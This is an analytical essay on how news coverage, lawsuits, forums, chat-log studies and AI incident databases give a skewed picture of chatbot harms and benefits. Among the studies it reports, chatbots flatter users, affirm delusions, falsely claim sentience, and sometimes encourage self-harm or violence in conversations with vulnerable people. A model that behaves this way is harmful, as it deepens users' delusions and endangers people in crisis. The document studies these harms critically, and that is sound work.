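Editors are cautious about identifying living children. In Italy, for example, a binding code for journalists called the Treviso Chart puts the rights of minors ahead of commercial considerations. Parents also have reasons to stay silent, since classmates and later employers could find an article about a 14-year-old's breakdown. If the child has died, parents may want the name known. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* drew on three public databases that rely heavily on news, and none of its incidents includes a child's own account.

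Most suicides never become news. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, a review of research on media and suicide, cites a finding that only about 1% of Australian suicides reached the media. One reason is that coverage can prompt imitation, and the World Health Organization advises journalists to show restraint. If the person had used a chatbot, an editor can have a public-interest reason to report a death that would otherwise have stayed private. A suicide after chatbot use is therefore probably much more likely to be reported than a similar suicide without it, and readers who mainly see cases involving chatbots can easily overestimate the chatbot's role.

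When newspapers do report a suicide, they often ignore the guidelines. In *Suicide in the press*, Davico, Arletti and colleagues (2024) examined 213 articles in Italy's three largest newspapers. Of these, 82% gave the method and none gave contact details for a helpline. Articles about chatbot cases included crisis resources somewhat more often, in 18 of the 71 that Chung and colleagues reviewed.

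### Seventy-one articles about 36 cases

The review by Chung and colleagues is the most detailed study of this coverage. They searched Google News, with some additional Google searches, in a private browser window so that past searches would not affect the results. Their main query combined terms such as "AI chatbot", "ChatGPT" and "character AI" with terms such as "psychosis", "suicide", "self harm", "delusion" and "hospitalization". They screened the first 100 results for each query. They included only articles from recognised news outlets, in English or French, that described a specific case in which someone's mental health worsened around the time of chatbot use.

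This produced 214 articles, of which 71 qualified. Two people coded each article using only what it contained. They did not check medical or court records because they were studying the coverage, not the events. Information was often missing from the articles, so the totals in the table vary.

| What the articles reported | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Outlet based in the United States | 48 of 71 | 68% |
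| Outlet based in Canada | 13 of 71 | 18% |
| Outlet based in France or the United Kingdom | 10 of 71 | 14% |
| ChatGPT involved | 51 of 71 | 72% |
| Character.AI involved | 10 of 71 | 14% |
| Suicide death | 35 of 61 | 57% |
| Psychiatric hospitalisation | 12 of 61 | 20% |
| Fatal outcome, minors | 19 of 21 | 90% |
| Fatal outcome, adults aged 18 to 64 | 17 of 35 | 49% |
| Chatbot's role "alleged" | 33 of 61 | 54% |
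| Chatbot "contributed to" the outcome | 14 of 61 | 23% |
| Chatbot "caused" the outcome | 5 of 61 | 8% |
| Police or medical documents as main evidence | 1 of 61 | 2% |

The search itself favored severe cases. An article about a user who became lonelier, or who followed bad advice about a marriage, would probably not have matched any of the queries. The queries also affected which products appeared, because they named only ChatGPT and Character.AI and paired each with "suicide" in a separate query. Their shares of the coverage are therefore a poor guide to which chatbot is more dangerous, even before accounting for how many people use each one.

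Chung and colleagues looked for articles from November 2022 onwards, but all 71 in their sample appeared between 16 September 2025 and 19 January 2026. News outlets had covered Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies widely in October 2024, yet the sample includes none of those articles, most likely because Google News favours recent articles and the researchers stopped at 100 results. The sample therefore covers four busy months, including the day in November 2025 when lawyers filed seven suits against OpenAI, and cannot show how coverage developed over three years.

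The percentages also count articles rather than cases, so a death that five outlets covered counts five times. The abstract calls the 61 articles with complete coding "cases", but there were only 36 cases. This could make a large difference to the results. If each suicide attracted about three articles and each other case slightly more than one, the 35 articles about suicides and the 26 about other outcomes would come from about 12 suicides and 24 other cases. Suicides would then make up 33% of cases, not 57%. These numbers of articles per case are hypothetical, and the true share could be higher or lower than 33%. Chung and colleagues linked each article to a case and published their dataset, so readers should be able to recalculate the shares by case.

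Collecting cases through a research questionnaire gives a very different mix. Only four of the 185 accounts in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* described a death by suicide. Because people cannot report their own deaths, a fairer figure is 4% of the 90 accounts from relatives, partners and friends. This sample is also self-selected, and bereaved families may prefer to talk to a lawyer or a reporter than to fill in a questionnaire.

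Chung and colleagues found fairly careful causal language in the articles they coded, only 8% of which used "caused". They had expected many to use stronger causal language than the evidence supported. Reporters may have written "alleged" partly because they were describing legal complaints, where it is the standard word. But only 4 of the 71 articles explicitly offered another explanation, such as an earlier illness or drug use, so a reader can come away convinced that the chatbot was responsible even if the reporter never wrote that.

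### Why most of the reported minors had died

The review's most striking result is the gap between minors and adults. Chatbots may be deadlier for teenagers, but press coverage could produce the same gap even if the risk were equal.

Of the articles about minors, 19 reported fatal outcomes and 2 reported other outcomes, compared with 17 and 18 of the articles about adults. The ratio of fatal to other outcomes was therefore about ten times as high for minors, which raises the question of whether editorial choices could create a difference that large.

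Davico and colleagues found at least as strong a preference for young victims. Minors account for less than 2% of suicides in Italy, but they were 11.5% of the cases in the newspapers. Their cases also received an average of 3.2 articles each, compared with 1.6 for adults. Together, these figures mean that a minor's suicide generated more than ten times as much coverage as an adult's. This comparison is rough because the study included attempted and suspected suicides, while the official figures count only deaths. The preference is also not universal. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* cites research finding that Chinese newspapers gave too much coverage to people under 25 and Australian media gave too much to the elderly.

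The preference is probably weaker for chatbot cases, because an adult's death after months of conversation with ChatGPT is also unusual enough to be news. Privacy also weakens it by keeping non-fatal cases among minors out of the press. An adult who recovers from a delusion can give an interview about it, while a 15-year-old usually needs a parent's consent and an editor's approval. Of the articles about non-fatal harm, 18 were about adults and only two were about minors.

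Here too, news outlets may have covered the same cases repeatedly, so the 21 articles about minors may describe only a handful of children. All ten Character.AI articles were about minors, and eight reported a suicide. A few famous cases could account for much of the 90%.

### Diagnoses that doctors had missed

Favourable stories go through a similar selection. One of the best known concerns a boy named Alex, whose mother, Courtney, took him to 17 doctors over three years without getting an answer. She told The Independent that she entered his MRI notes into ChatGPT line by line, along with the detail that he would not sit cross-legged. The chatbot led her to tethered cord syndrome, a condition in which tissue attaches the spinal cord to the spine and restricts its movement. A neurosurgeon, Holly Gilmer, confirmed the diagnosis and treated him, according to *Partners in Diagnosis* (2024),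 an NEJM AI Grand Rounds podcast episode with both women.

The case appeals to editors because it has a sick child, a determined mother, 17 baffled doctors and a surgeon who can vouch for the result. The surgeon's confirmation makes it stronger evidence than most testimonials. But if another mother had entered her son's notes and the chatbot had made a wrong suggestion, she might have paid for a specialist, learned nothing and gone back to the waiting list, and the news would not have covered it.

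Some success stories also include evidence of how chatbots fail. The Star's *Doctors couldn't help them. They rolled the dice with AI* (2026) describes Gamwell, a clinician who had spent years with diagnoses that did not fit. She asked ChatGPT for ten possibilities and rejected many of them in a conversation of more than 12,000 words. One of its suggestions, a vascular disease called pelvic congestion syndrome, proved correct, and surgery ended her symptoms. Her training helped her discard the bad suggestions, but a patient without it might have pursued several of them.

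A June 2026 study lets readers count the cases that an AI model failed to solve. ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026) reported that researchers from OpenAI and Boston Children's Hospital had used the model on the genetic data of 18 patients to solve cases that had stumped doctors for years. The researchers had in fact tried 376 unsolved cases, of which those 18, or 4.8%, were the successes, according to OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026). Seven of the 18 had already been diagnosed elsewhere, but those diagnoses were missing from the team's records. The other 11, or 2.9% of all the cases tried, were new diagnoses. The researchers did not measure how much time experts spent on false leads.

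A low success rate can still be valuable when earlier experts have failed. Vanderbilt University Medical Center reports on another study, in which language models found the diagnosis for 13.3% and 10.0% of patients in a network for undiagnosed diseases, compared with 5.6% for earlier clinical review. In both studies, specialists chose the cases and prepared the data, so the figures do not measure how often ChatGPT helps a patient who types in symptoms at home.

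Doctors who talk to reporters also see a selected group of patients. Sarah Diekman specialises in disorders such as POTS, a condition in which the heart races when a person stands up. In a 2026 feature carried by To Vima, she said that patients who had identified POTS with a chatbot now came to her within months of their first symptoms. People whom a chatbot wrongly steers towards another illness go to a different clinic, and people whom it falsely reassures may not go to any.

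Companies can then retell the best stories to their own audiences. OpenAI Academy's *When answers ran out, she asked ChatGPT* (2026) retells the case of Lauren Bannon, whose thyroid cancer was found after ChatGPT suggested a different thyroid disease and a blood test for it. The test led to scans and a biopsy. The chatbot was useful, but finding the cancer also took some luck.

News coverage leaves out ordinary benefits as well as ordinary failures. If ChatGPT correctly tells someone that a rash is probably eczema, or helps them prepare for a doctor's appointment, there is no story. Coverage of dramatic diagnoses can therefore make chatbots seem to solve medical mysteries more often than they do, while most of the help they give goes unreported.

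### What reporters add

Reporters can ask for the whole conversation instead of the excerpts that a family or lawyer has chosen, check that it is genuine, and show it to independent experts. Courts and databases usually can't do this. Reporters can also write about someone who has no legal claim. In August 2025, for example, The New York Times published an analysis of the full chat history of Allan Brooks, a Canadian who had come to believe over three weeks that he and ChatGPT had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. He didn't sue OpenAI until that November.

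Such work takes time, and most coverage involves less of it. Chung and colleagues classed 12 of their 71 articles as investigative and 28 as breaking news. But doctors and researchers can learn what to look for from a single well-documented case. In an article that Stuff republished, a member of Chung's team compares the situation to the first reports of babies with severe birth defects from thalidomide, which came before epidemiologists confirmed that the drug was the cause.

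## Who posts about being helped or harmed

People can post on Reddit and similar forums about how a chatbot helped or harmed them without a lawyer taking the case or an editor finding the story interesting. These posts are in some ways closer to ordinary experience than lawsuits or news stories, since they include people who were lonely and felt a little better. But the writer still has to be alive and well enough to write, connect the outcome with the chatbot, and care enough to post. The post also has to suit the forum's members and get past its moderators.

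### People who cannot write, or do not yet know

People who have died cannot post, so someone else has to report their cases. The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, collects accounts through two online forms, one for users and one for people who know them. Of the 185 accounts in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, 95 came from users and 90 from others, mostly relatives and partners. All four suicide deaths were in the second group. If the project had used only the form for users, it would have recorded suicide attempts but no deaths.

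The two groups also described different things:

| What the account mentioned | Accounts by users (95) | Accounts by others (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of insight | 22% | 60% |
| Social isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Relationship breakdown | 19% | 48% |
| Recovery | 8% | 0% |
| Companionship as a reason for use | 32% | 8% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21% | 1% |

People who lose insight, meaning they no longer recognise that their beliefs may be a symptom of illness, are unlikely to report it. This may be why loss of insight appears so much more often in other people's accounts. Those accounts may also describe worse cases, and some of the differences could arise because the forms asked different questions. A collection that relies only on users or only on relatives will miss much of what the other group knows, since relatives seem to notice the withdrawal and the broken marriage, and users know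 what the chatbot said.

Even people who know something is wrong may not be able to explain it. The Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes Jim, a 51-year-old sign-maker from the west of England who talked to the chatbot Grok for hours a day, stopped sleeping and thought he was dying of a brain haemorrhage. He suspected the chatbot but could not make himself understood. His family encouraged him to use his laptop because nothing else kept him still, and after he entered a psychiatric hospital it took months for anyone to connect his illness to the chatbot. He learned of the Human Line Project only after he had recovered, when he bought a phone with a built-in news feature and happened to see an article about the project, and he might otherwise never have become one of its cases.

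People who are still deluded can report a harm as a benefit. James, a man from upstate New York, came to believe that ChatGPT was alive and spent $900 on equipment to free it from OpenAI, according to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). He told friends that he was excited about an AI project, and would probably have written a glowing testimonial that month. He came to see the same conversations as harmful when he read in The New York Times about Allan Brooks, a Canadian who thought he had made a mathematical discovery with ChatGPT.

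### Who has a reason to post

Strong feelings in either direction give people a reason to post. When OpenAI first tried to retire GPT-4o, the model known for flattering its users, so many of them protested that the company restored it for paying subscribers. Some held a funeral when OpenAI retired it in February 2026. Users who had found the model cloying, or had barely noticed which model they were using, had little reason to join in. Similarly, someone who got sensible advice about a difficult sister and then called her has no obvious reason to tell strangers.

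People who stop using a product also tend to leave its forums. Someone who was bored by a companion app or felt worse after using it may post one complaint and leave, while a contented user may post every week for years. This makes satisfied users overrepresented, and counting posts instead of people increases the bias. Forums for people who have given up chatbots have the opposite bias, because users who are happy with a companion have little reason to be there.

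Members then decide which stories are welcome. Trolls disrupted early versions of the Human Line Project's support group, so it now vets people who want to take part, according to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*. Vetting is a sensible way to protect people in distress, but it also makes the membership more uniform. Dex, a moderator whose marriage ended after his wife began communicating with spirits through ChatGPT, told Michigan Public that the hardest situation is when someone just out of a delusion still speaks of their chatbot with reverence. Such talk can upset the relatives in the group, and a newcomer who notices this may keep quiet about anything good in the experience.

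### What a companion forum shows

Forums for people who like their AI companions have the opposite slant. In *"My Boyfriend is AI"*, Pataranutaporn, Karny and colleagues (2025) studied a Reddit community of that name with more than 27,000 members. They used automated classifiers to sort the 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025 by theme and by the effects people described. About 25% of the posts described a clear net benefit to the writer's life, and 3% a net harm. The most common benefits were less loneliness and support that was always available, each in about 12% of posts. Emotional dependence came up in 9.5%, and suicidal thoughts in 1.7%.

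These figures describe popular posts in a community for people with AI partners. Reddit ranks posts largely by votes, and the members who vote are mostly people who want such relationships to go well. A sad post about giving up a companion could easily get fewer votes than a picture of a happy couple, and so miss the sample. The forum also restricts discussion of whether AI is sentient, but a belief that the AI was conscious was one of the most common warning signs in the Human Line accounts, mentioned in 31% of them. In most of the forum posts, the writer did not say whether their life had improved or got worse, and that omission is not evidence of either.

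ChatGPT was the most common chatbot in both collections. The Human Line Project asked for and received reports of harm, while posts on the companion forum were mostly positive. Averaging the two would not show how common harms or benefits are among all users, because nobody knows what fraction of users either group represents.

Researchers can learn more from forum posts if they don't rely on what people say the chatbot did. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), Yuan, Zhang and colleagues followed Reddit users over time and compared how language changed among people who took up AI companions and similar users who did not. Companion users expressed more emotion and wrote more about other people, but they also used more language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. This comparison removes some of the bias in testimonials because nobody had to judge whether the companion had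 helped. It still covers only people who post on Reddit, and some people may take up a companion because their lives are getting worse.

### Why sincere accounts can be wrong

A user knows how they felt before and after using a chatbot, but not how they would have felt without it. Natural recovery can make a useless chatbot look helpful, and so can regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually extreme measurement to be followed by one closer to the average. Suppose someone's mood varies around 5 out of 10, and they open ChatGPT on a night when it is 2. A week later it will probably be higher, even if their average mood has not improved.

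Suppose 1,000 people start talking to a chatbot at their worst point, and half of them would feel better a month later anyway. If the chatbot does nothing, 500 people can still sincerely thank it. If it helps 100 people who would not otherwise have improved, 600 can thank it, but 500 of them are wrong about the reason. If it prevents 100 recoveries, 400 people still feel better and may recommend it. If one in ten of the people who improve writes a post, there will be 50, 60 or 40 grateful posts, respectively. A reader who sees only the posts can't tell which of the three cases produced them. The writers can't tell whether the chatbot helped them either, because those it helped and those who would have recovered anyway have had much the same experience.

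The same problem affects accounts of harm. Someone at the start of a manic episode may sleep little and have a lot to say, so all-night conversations with a chatbot can be an early symptom of the illness as well as a cause. Months later, the person or a relative may read about AI psychosis, look back at the chat history and conclude that the chatbot caused the illness. They may be right, but the conversations are also the part of the illness that left a written record. A run of bad nights, a change of medication or a family history of psychosis may be just as important and much easier to overlook.

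A single account can also contain both harm and benefit. Brooks is known as a victim of ChatGPT, but he stopped believing in his discovery with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which eventually told him that ChatGPT's claims were impossible. If Gemini had talked him out of the idea on the first afternoon, there would have been no story, and no public record of the benefit or the harm it prevented.

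### The Human Line Project

The Human Line Project is the best-known collection of first-person accounts of harm. Etienne Brisson, a business coach from Quebec, started it in March 2025, during a relative's three-week stay in a psychiatric hospital. The relative believed that ChatGPT was sentient. Brisson looked for similar stories on Reddit and wrote to the people who posted them. He told Michigan Public that in the first week he messaged about 25 people and got around 10 replies, six of which described a death or a hospitalisation.

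Six of the ten people who replied to Brisson had cases that severe, but about 15 others did not reply. The share among everyone he contacted would be 24% if none of those 15 had such a case and 84% if all of them did. The range could be even wider, because Brisson sent his questionnaires to more than 100 people in all, according to Patriquin (2025) in *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI*. Everyone he contacted had already posted about a delusion involving AI, so even a complete set of replies would provide little evidence about other users.

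The project's staff and volunteers still search forums for stories of harm and send out questionnaires, but some people now come to the group after reading about it, as James and Jim did. The project had documented more than 240 cases by November 2025, according to Patriquin, and 376 by April 2026, according to Pulitzer Center. In May the total was 414, from 31 countries, according to a BBC report described in The Asia Business Daily's *"Went Outside at Dawn Armed, Threatened Wife"... Cases of 'AI-Induced Delusions' Spreading*. More people reported harm, but this doesn't show that harm became more common, because a cumulative count can only go up and each article about the group can bring in people whose troubles began long before.

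The project also refers people to lawyers, reporters and researchers, so one case can appear in several kinds of source. Brooks, for example, posted on Reddit, received one of Brisson's questionnaires, told his story to The New York Times and became the project's first employee. The project also referred him to the lawyers who filed his suit against OpenAI. A forum post, a newspaper story and a court filing may therefore all describe the same case. This overlap does not make his account less credible, but it makes agreement between these sources weaker evidence of a widespread problem than it looks.

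*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* breaks down the accounts that the project received between August 2025 and February 2026. The project gave the researchers 237 responses, and they removed those that were empty, duplicated or too lacking in detail to use. They removed 31% of the users' own responses but only 10% of those from other people. The remaining 185 accounts included four suicides, three suicide attempts and 39 hospital admissions, of which 16 were involuntary. Clinicians coded the accounts, but nobody checked them against medical records.

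### Harm in people with no previous mental illness

Many reports of AI psychosis stress that the person had no history of mental illness. Of the 185 accounts, 60 mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis and 125 (68%) did not. But the form for relatives and friends had no question about diagnoses. Of the 95 users who wrote about themselves, 52 mentioned a diagnosis and 43 (45%) did not. Some of those 43 may have had an undiagnosed illness, or may have preferred not to mention a diagnosis.

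Neither percentage is the risk for people without a psychiatric history. Most chatbot users have no such history, so they could make up a large share of the cases even if their individual risk were low. Comparing the two groups requires knowing how common diagnoses are among users:

relative risk with a diagnosis = (share of cases with ÷ share of users with) ÷ (share of cases without ÷ share of users without)

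Suppose 20% of users have a diagnosis. Based on the figures from users' own accounts, people with a diagnosis would then have about 4.9 times the risk of people without one, or (55% ÷ 20%) ÷ (45% ÷ 80%), even though almost half of the cases came from people without one. With the 68% figure instead, their risk would be less than twice as high, so one missing question on a form can change the result a great deal.

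The calculation also assumes that both groups are equally likely to report harm. That may be wrong, because a breakdown is more surprising in someone without a diagnosis, and that person or their family may look harder for an outside cause. If people without a diagnosis were twice as likely to report, the true relative risk would be nearly ten. Even with a correct ratio, we still wouldn't know how many users in either group come to harm. The accounts give some reason to doubt that only people with a known illness are affected, but they can't be used to estimate the risk to everyone else.

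### What 19 chat logs contain

Chat logs record what a chatbot said, which people giving testimonials can forget or reinterpret. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses the conversations of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, and 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o.

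The researchers recruited some participants through a survey that they ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and advertised on social media, in public announcements and by word of mouth. The Human Line Project supplied other logs after removing identifying details, and journalists referred some of the people whose stories they had investigated. Participants had to have kept their conversations and be willing to let strangers read them. The researchers left out logs that were not in English, that they could not easily process, or that showed no sign of delusions.

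The researchers developed 28 codes for what a message might contain, including flattery and agreement, romance or friendship, delusional content, mental health, and violence and self-harm. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each message with the three before it and scored how well each code applied. On a sample of 560 messages, its decisions matched the majority of human raters 78% of the time. Agreement was much worse for some codes, and barely better than chance for the one covering chatbots' false claims about their own abilities. Because suicidal and violent messages were sensitive, two researchers checked every one that the model flagged. They confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal messages but only 82 of 133 violent ones.

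More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed sycophancy, meaning flattery or excessive agreement. The chatbots told users that the users or their ideas had grand significance in 37.5% of messages, and implied that they themselves were sentient in 21.2%. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to turn romantic.

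Chatbots responded inconsistently to users in crisis. When users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. The paper gives two figures for how often chatbots encouraged violent thoughts, 17% in one place and a third in another. One of the 19 participants died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

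These percentages can't be applied to all chatbot conversations. To learn whether sycophancy is a sign of danger, we would need to know how common it is in conversations that ended well. If 70% of the messages in harmless logs were also sycophantic by the same definition, the figure would not help distinguish harmful logs from harmless ones. This is plausible because one of the codes for sycophancy covers summarising what the user has just said, which chatbots do constantly. That code appeared in 36% of the chatbots' messages. Moore and colleagues say that their codes describe what happened to these participants and cannot be used to classify other logs as delusional or not.

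The way the researchers chose the logs also helps explain why all 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. Treating it as sentient was one of the codes for delusional content, and they had excluded logs without such content. A user harmed in another way, for example by following bad medical advice from a chatbot they regarded as a tool, would not have been in the sample. The result is therefore weak evidence of how common the belief that a chatbot is sentient is among all people harmed by chatbots.

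Other results depend less on how the sample was chosen. In the logs, widely used chatbots claimed to be sentient in conversations with vulnerable people, and sometimes encouraged suicide or violence. Even in a small, self-selected sample, a single authentic log is enough to show that a chatbot can behave this way. Estimating how often chatbots do so, and how often anyone is worse off as a result, would require logs from users who never thought they had anything to report.

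## How incident databases are filled, and how they compare with mandatory reports

Lawsuits, news articles and forum posts are scattered, so several organisations collect them in public databases of AI incidents. Researchers and journalists count the entries, and the totals can look like official statistics. But a case usually enters a database only after it makes the news and a volunteer or a piece of software picks it up. The two best-known databases collect cases in very different ways.

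### Volunteers and editors

The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, relies on people to send in links. Most are to news articles, but some are to legal filings, academic papers or social media posts. An editor decides whether the material describes a harm or near harm involving an AI system, and groups reports of the same event under one incident number, so a death that 30 newspapers cover should count once. Mengesha and colleagues report that most contributors submit stories they happen to read, although some set up keyword alerts or use translation software to search the foreign press.

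Around May 2026 the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions. Of these, 123 named contributors sent 4,932, or 84%, an average of 40 each. The other 934 came from an unknown number of anonymous people. Mengesha and colleagues don't say how the submissions were divided among the 123, but in volunteer projects a few people often do most of the work. What this small group reads, and in which languages, strongly affects what the database contains. By mid-November the newest entry on the database's home page was number 1828.

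Editors' interests also affect which incidents the database records. It added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, and at least 15 of them concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026), an editor at the database, explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that these came from a deliberate search. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there and worked backwards through the local press. The search preserved cases that foreign media had mostly ignored, but Atherton warns readers not to rank countries by new entries, which would make Kosovo look like a world centre of AI harm.

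The same batch includes 11 incidents that Atherton groups under chatbots and interpersonal, self-harm or violence risks. At least eight of them date from 2025 or earlier, so a chart of new entries by month would make old harms look like a rise in the summer of 2026. At least five involve killings or attacks on other people, which are probably a tiny share of what goes wrong when people ask chatbots for advice.

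The database's overall growth is also hard to interpret. Incident reports rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to the TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026). Atherton told Booth that part of the rise reflects closer media scrutiny of AI.

### Software and news clusters

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger collection that depends far less on people. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps that follow:

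1. The software retrieves about 1,000 clusters of AI-related articles a day.
2. One language model discards clusters that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, in which AI led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could.
3. The models classify the individual articles in the same way, and the cluster takes the most common label.
4. Another model writes a title and summary from three of the articles, and checks the ten most similar existing entries to see whether any of them should be merged with the new one.

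The OECD does not independently verify the articles. It adds articles to an entry for four days after the event, and warns that later ones are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". Coverage of a minor car crash may end within four days, but a suicide after chatbot use can return to the news for years. Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death, for example, gave reporters new reasons to write about the death for two years. The check for similar entries should catch some repeats, but each round of coverage could still add another incident.

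Around May 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* contained 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. By 5 December it listed about 19,660 of the two combined, up from about 18,935 when its newest entry was dated 10 November, an increase of about 29 a day. The latest entries include warnings about AI from Bill Gates and the head of MI6, and two entries for the same fall in the price of Bitcoin. The monitor labels the warnings as hazards, but a combined total counts them together with incidents in which people died.

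In September 2026, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (*Whose Risks Count?*, 2026) combined these two databases with a third, the AIAAIC Repository. They kept only the OECD entries that described an actual harm to which AI had contributed, and merged duplicates. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016, 6,129 of them from the OECD. The OECD's monitor had listed 9,218 incidents about four months earlier, so roughly a third or more had dropped out, some because another database already had the case.

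Companies could fill some of the gaps in the news by reporting their own incidents, but they rarely do. An essay on the AI Incident Database's website says that companies and governments have not shared their incidents as the database's founders had hoped. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

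### From 77 entries to three cases

Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for conversations in which a US user had sought support and a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They then examined the matching entries.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries, 2024 | 2 | 8 |
| Matching entries, 2025 | 12 | 77 |
| Individual cases, 2024 | 2 | 1 |
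| Individual cases, 2025 | 6 | 3 |
| Number of harms, 2025 | 10,014 to 110,025 | 4 (after cleaning) |

The OECD matches rose almost tenfold in a year, but after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles, the increase was from one case to three. Individual cases in the AI Incident Database rose from two to six, and both counts are so small that they could easily triple by chance.

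The enormous range in the last row comes from composite narratives, which are reports about a pattern or a warning that a database logs as an incident. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model estimate how many harms each entry in the AI Incident Database represented. Three of the 12 entries for 2025 were composite narratives: a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI, OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking, and an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm. The last two account for nearly the whole total. But OpenAI's figure included users whether or not ChatGPT had made their suicidal thoughts worse. Under this method, a company can add thousands of harms to its record just by publishing a safety statistic.

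Another three of the 12 entries were safety tests, in which testers prompted the chatbots to give bad answers. These are useful evidence of what a chatbot can do, but they are not cases of someone coming to harm.

The OECD monitor has many more composite narratives. One entry from February 2026, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*, treats the publication of a study of 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients as the incident. It would be wrong to count this entry as one harm, because the study covers more than one patient whose symptoms may have worsened, and much worse to count it as 54,000, which is the number of patients whose records the researchers searched. Another entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Mental Health Harms and Suicides Among Youth*, summarises "multiple reports" about American teenagers. Some of the deaths behind those reports probably have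 their own entries, so they could be counted twice.

The cleaned figures have the opposite problem, since they leave out many cases that were already public. By early November 2025, a tracker of product-liability suits against AI companies listed 13 suits. Some of those concerned earlier injuries or other kinds of harm, but the three cases in the cleaned figures for all of 2025 still looks low. The lawsuits are a better starting point for a list of known cases.

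### A test against mandatory reports

Cleaning an incident database cannot show whether the number of remaining cases rises and falls with the amount of harm. Checking this requires a more complete record, which does not exist for chatbots but does for self-driving cars in California. Companies that test these cars on public roads must report collisions to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, even if no reporter hears about them.

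Abraham and colleagues compared the DMV reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database had between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while the DMV had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, so collisions explained only about 1.5% of the variation in database incidents (0.123 squared). To allow for delays in news coverage, the researchers also shifted the series by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation was 0.199, with database incidents two months behind collisions, but it was not statistically significant.

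They also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", based on the number of incidents and the recent trend. The phases from the two sources matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. This gives a kappa of 0.062, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

The clearest example of the difference came in October 2023, when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian and the company suspended its service. Cruise's collisions in the DMV records fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the AI Incident Database, the average number of self-driving incidents rose slightly in the six months after the suspension, though the rise was not statistically significant. A reader with only the database would have seen no sign that Cruise's collisions had almost stopped.

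This comparison is weaker evidence against the database than it looks, because the two sources record different things. The DMV reports cover California, while the database includes incidents from elsewhere. Its self-driving category also includes Tesla cars with a human driver in charge and a complaint about misleading advertising. The DMV reports include scrapes too minor for the news. A fairer test would compare serious collisions in California with database incidents of the same kind. With at most four incidents a month, chance would also keep the correlation well below 1 even if the database contained a random sample of collisions.

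Another problem with the kappa is that the two sources could not have agreed in 46 of the 85 months. The database had no incidents in those months, which automatically put them in a phase called "no evidenced occurrence", and the DMV series was never in that phase. The sources agreed in 13 of the other 39 months.

The dates also contain an error. Abraham and colleagues say the comparison covers 85 months, but January 2019 to February 2025 is only 74. If they counted 85 months from January 2019, the comparison would run until January 2026, 11 months after their self-driving incidents end. Treating those months as incident-free would have made the sources look less alike than they are. The paper also gives the DMV's monthly range as 0 to 22 collisions but reports at least one in every month. The exact figures therefore need checking, although the Cruise example does not depend on them.

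Neither the correlation nor the kappa can be applied to chatbots, but there are reasons to expect a news-based count of chatbot harms to be at least as unreliable. A collision usually happens in public, damages something and involves a car with a known operator, whereas a harmful conversation is private, and someone has to find it and connect it with what happened next. Deaths may be an exception, because reporters cover them much more thoroughly than they cover minor collisions.

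Chatbot incidents can also be added late, as with Cruise, so entries about a model can keep appearing long after people have stopped using it. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, but that summer the AI Incident Database added an incident from March 2025 in which the model allegedly reinforced a man's delusions before he attempted suicide.

### What 1,331 incidents involving children leave out

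*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, the largest study of AI incidents involving children, draws on these databases. Of its 1,331 incidents, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The researchers removed duplicates and coded the incidents by hand, but the OECD's automated system had already selected 86% of them. The study covers every kind of AI, including robotaxis and school weapon detectors, so its totals are not counts of chatbot incidents.

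Sexualised images and sexual exploitation make up 447 of the incidents, about a third. Addiction or compulsive use accounts for 79 and self-harm for 69. The paper warns against using these counts to rank how common the harms are, because slow harms such as dependency are probably undercounted, as are harms to children in regions with little English-language coverage.

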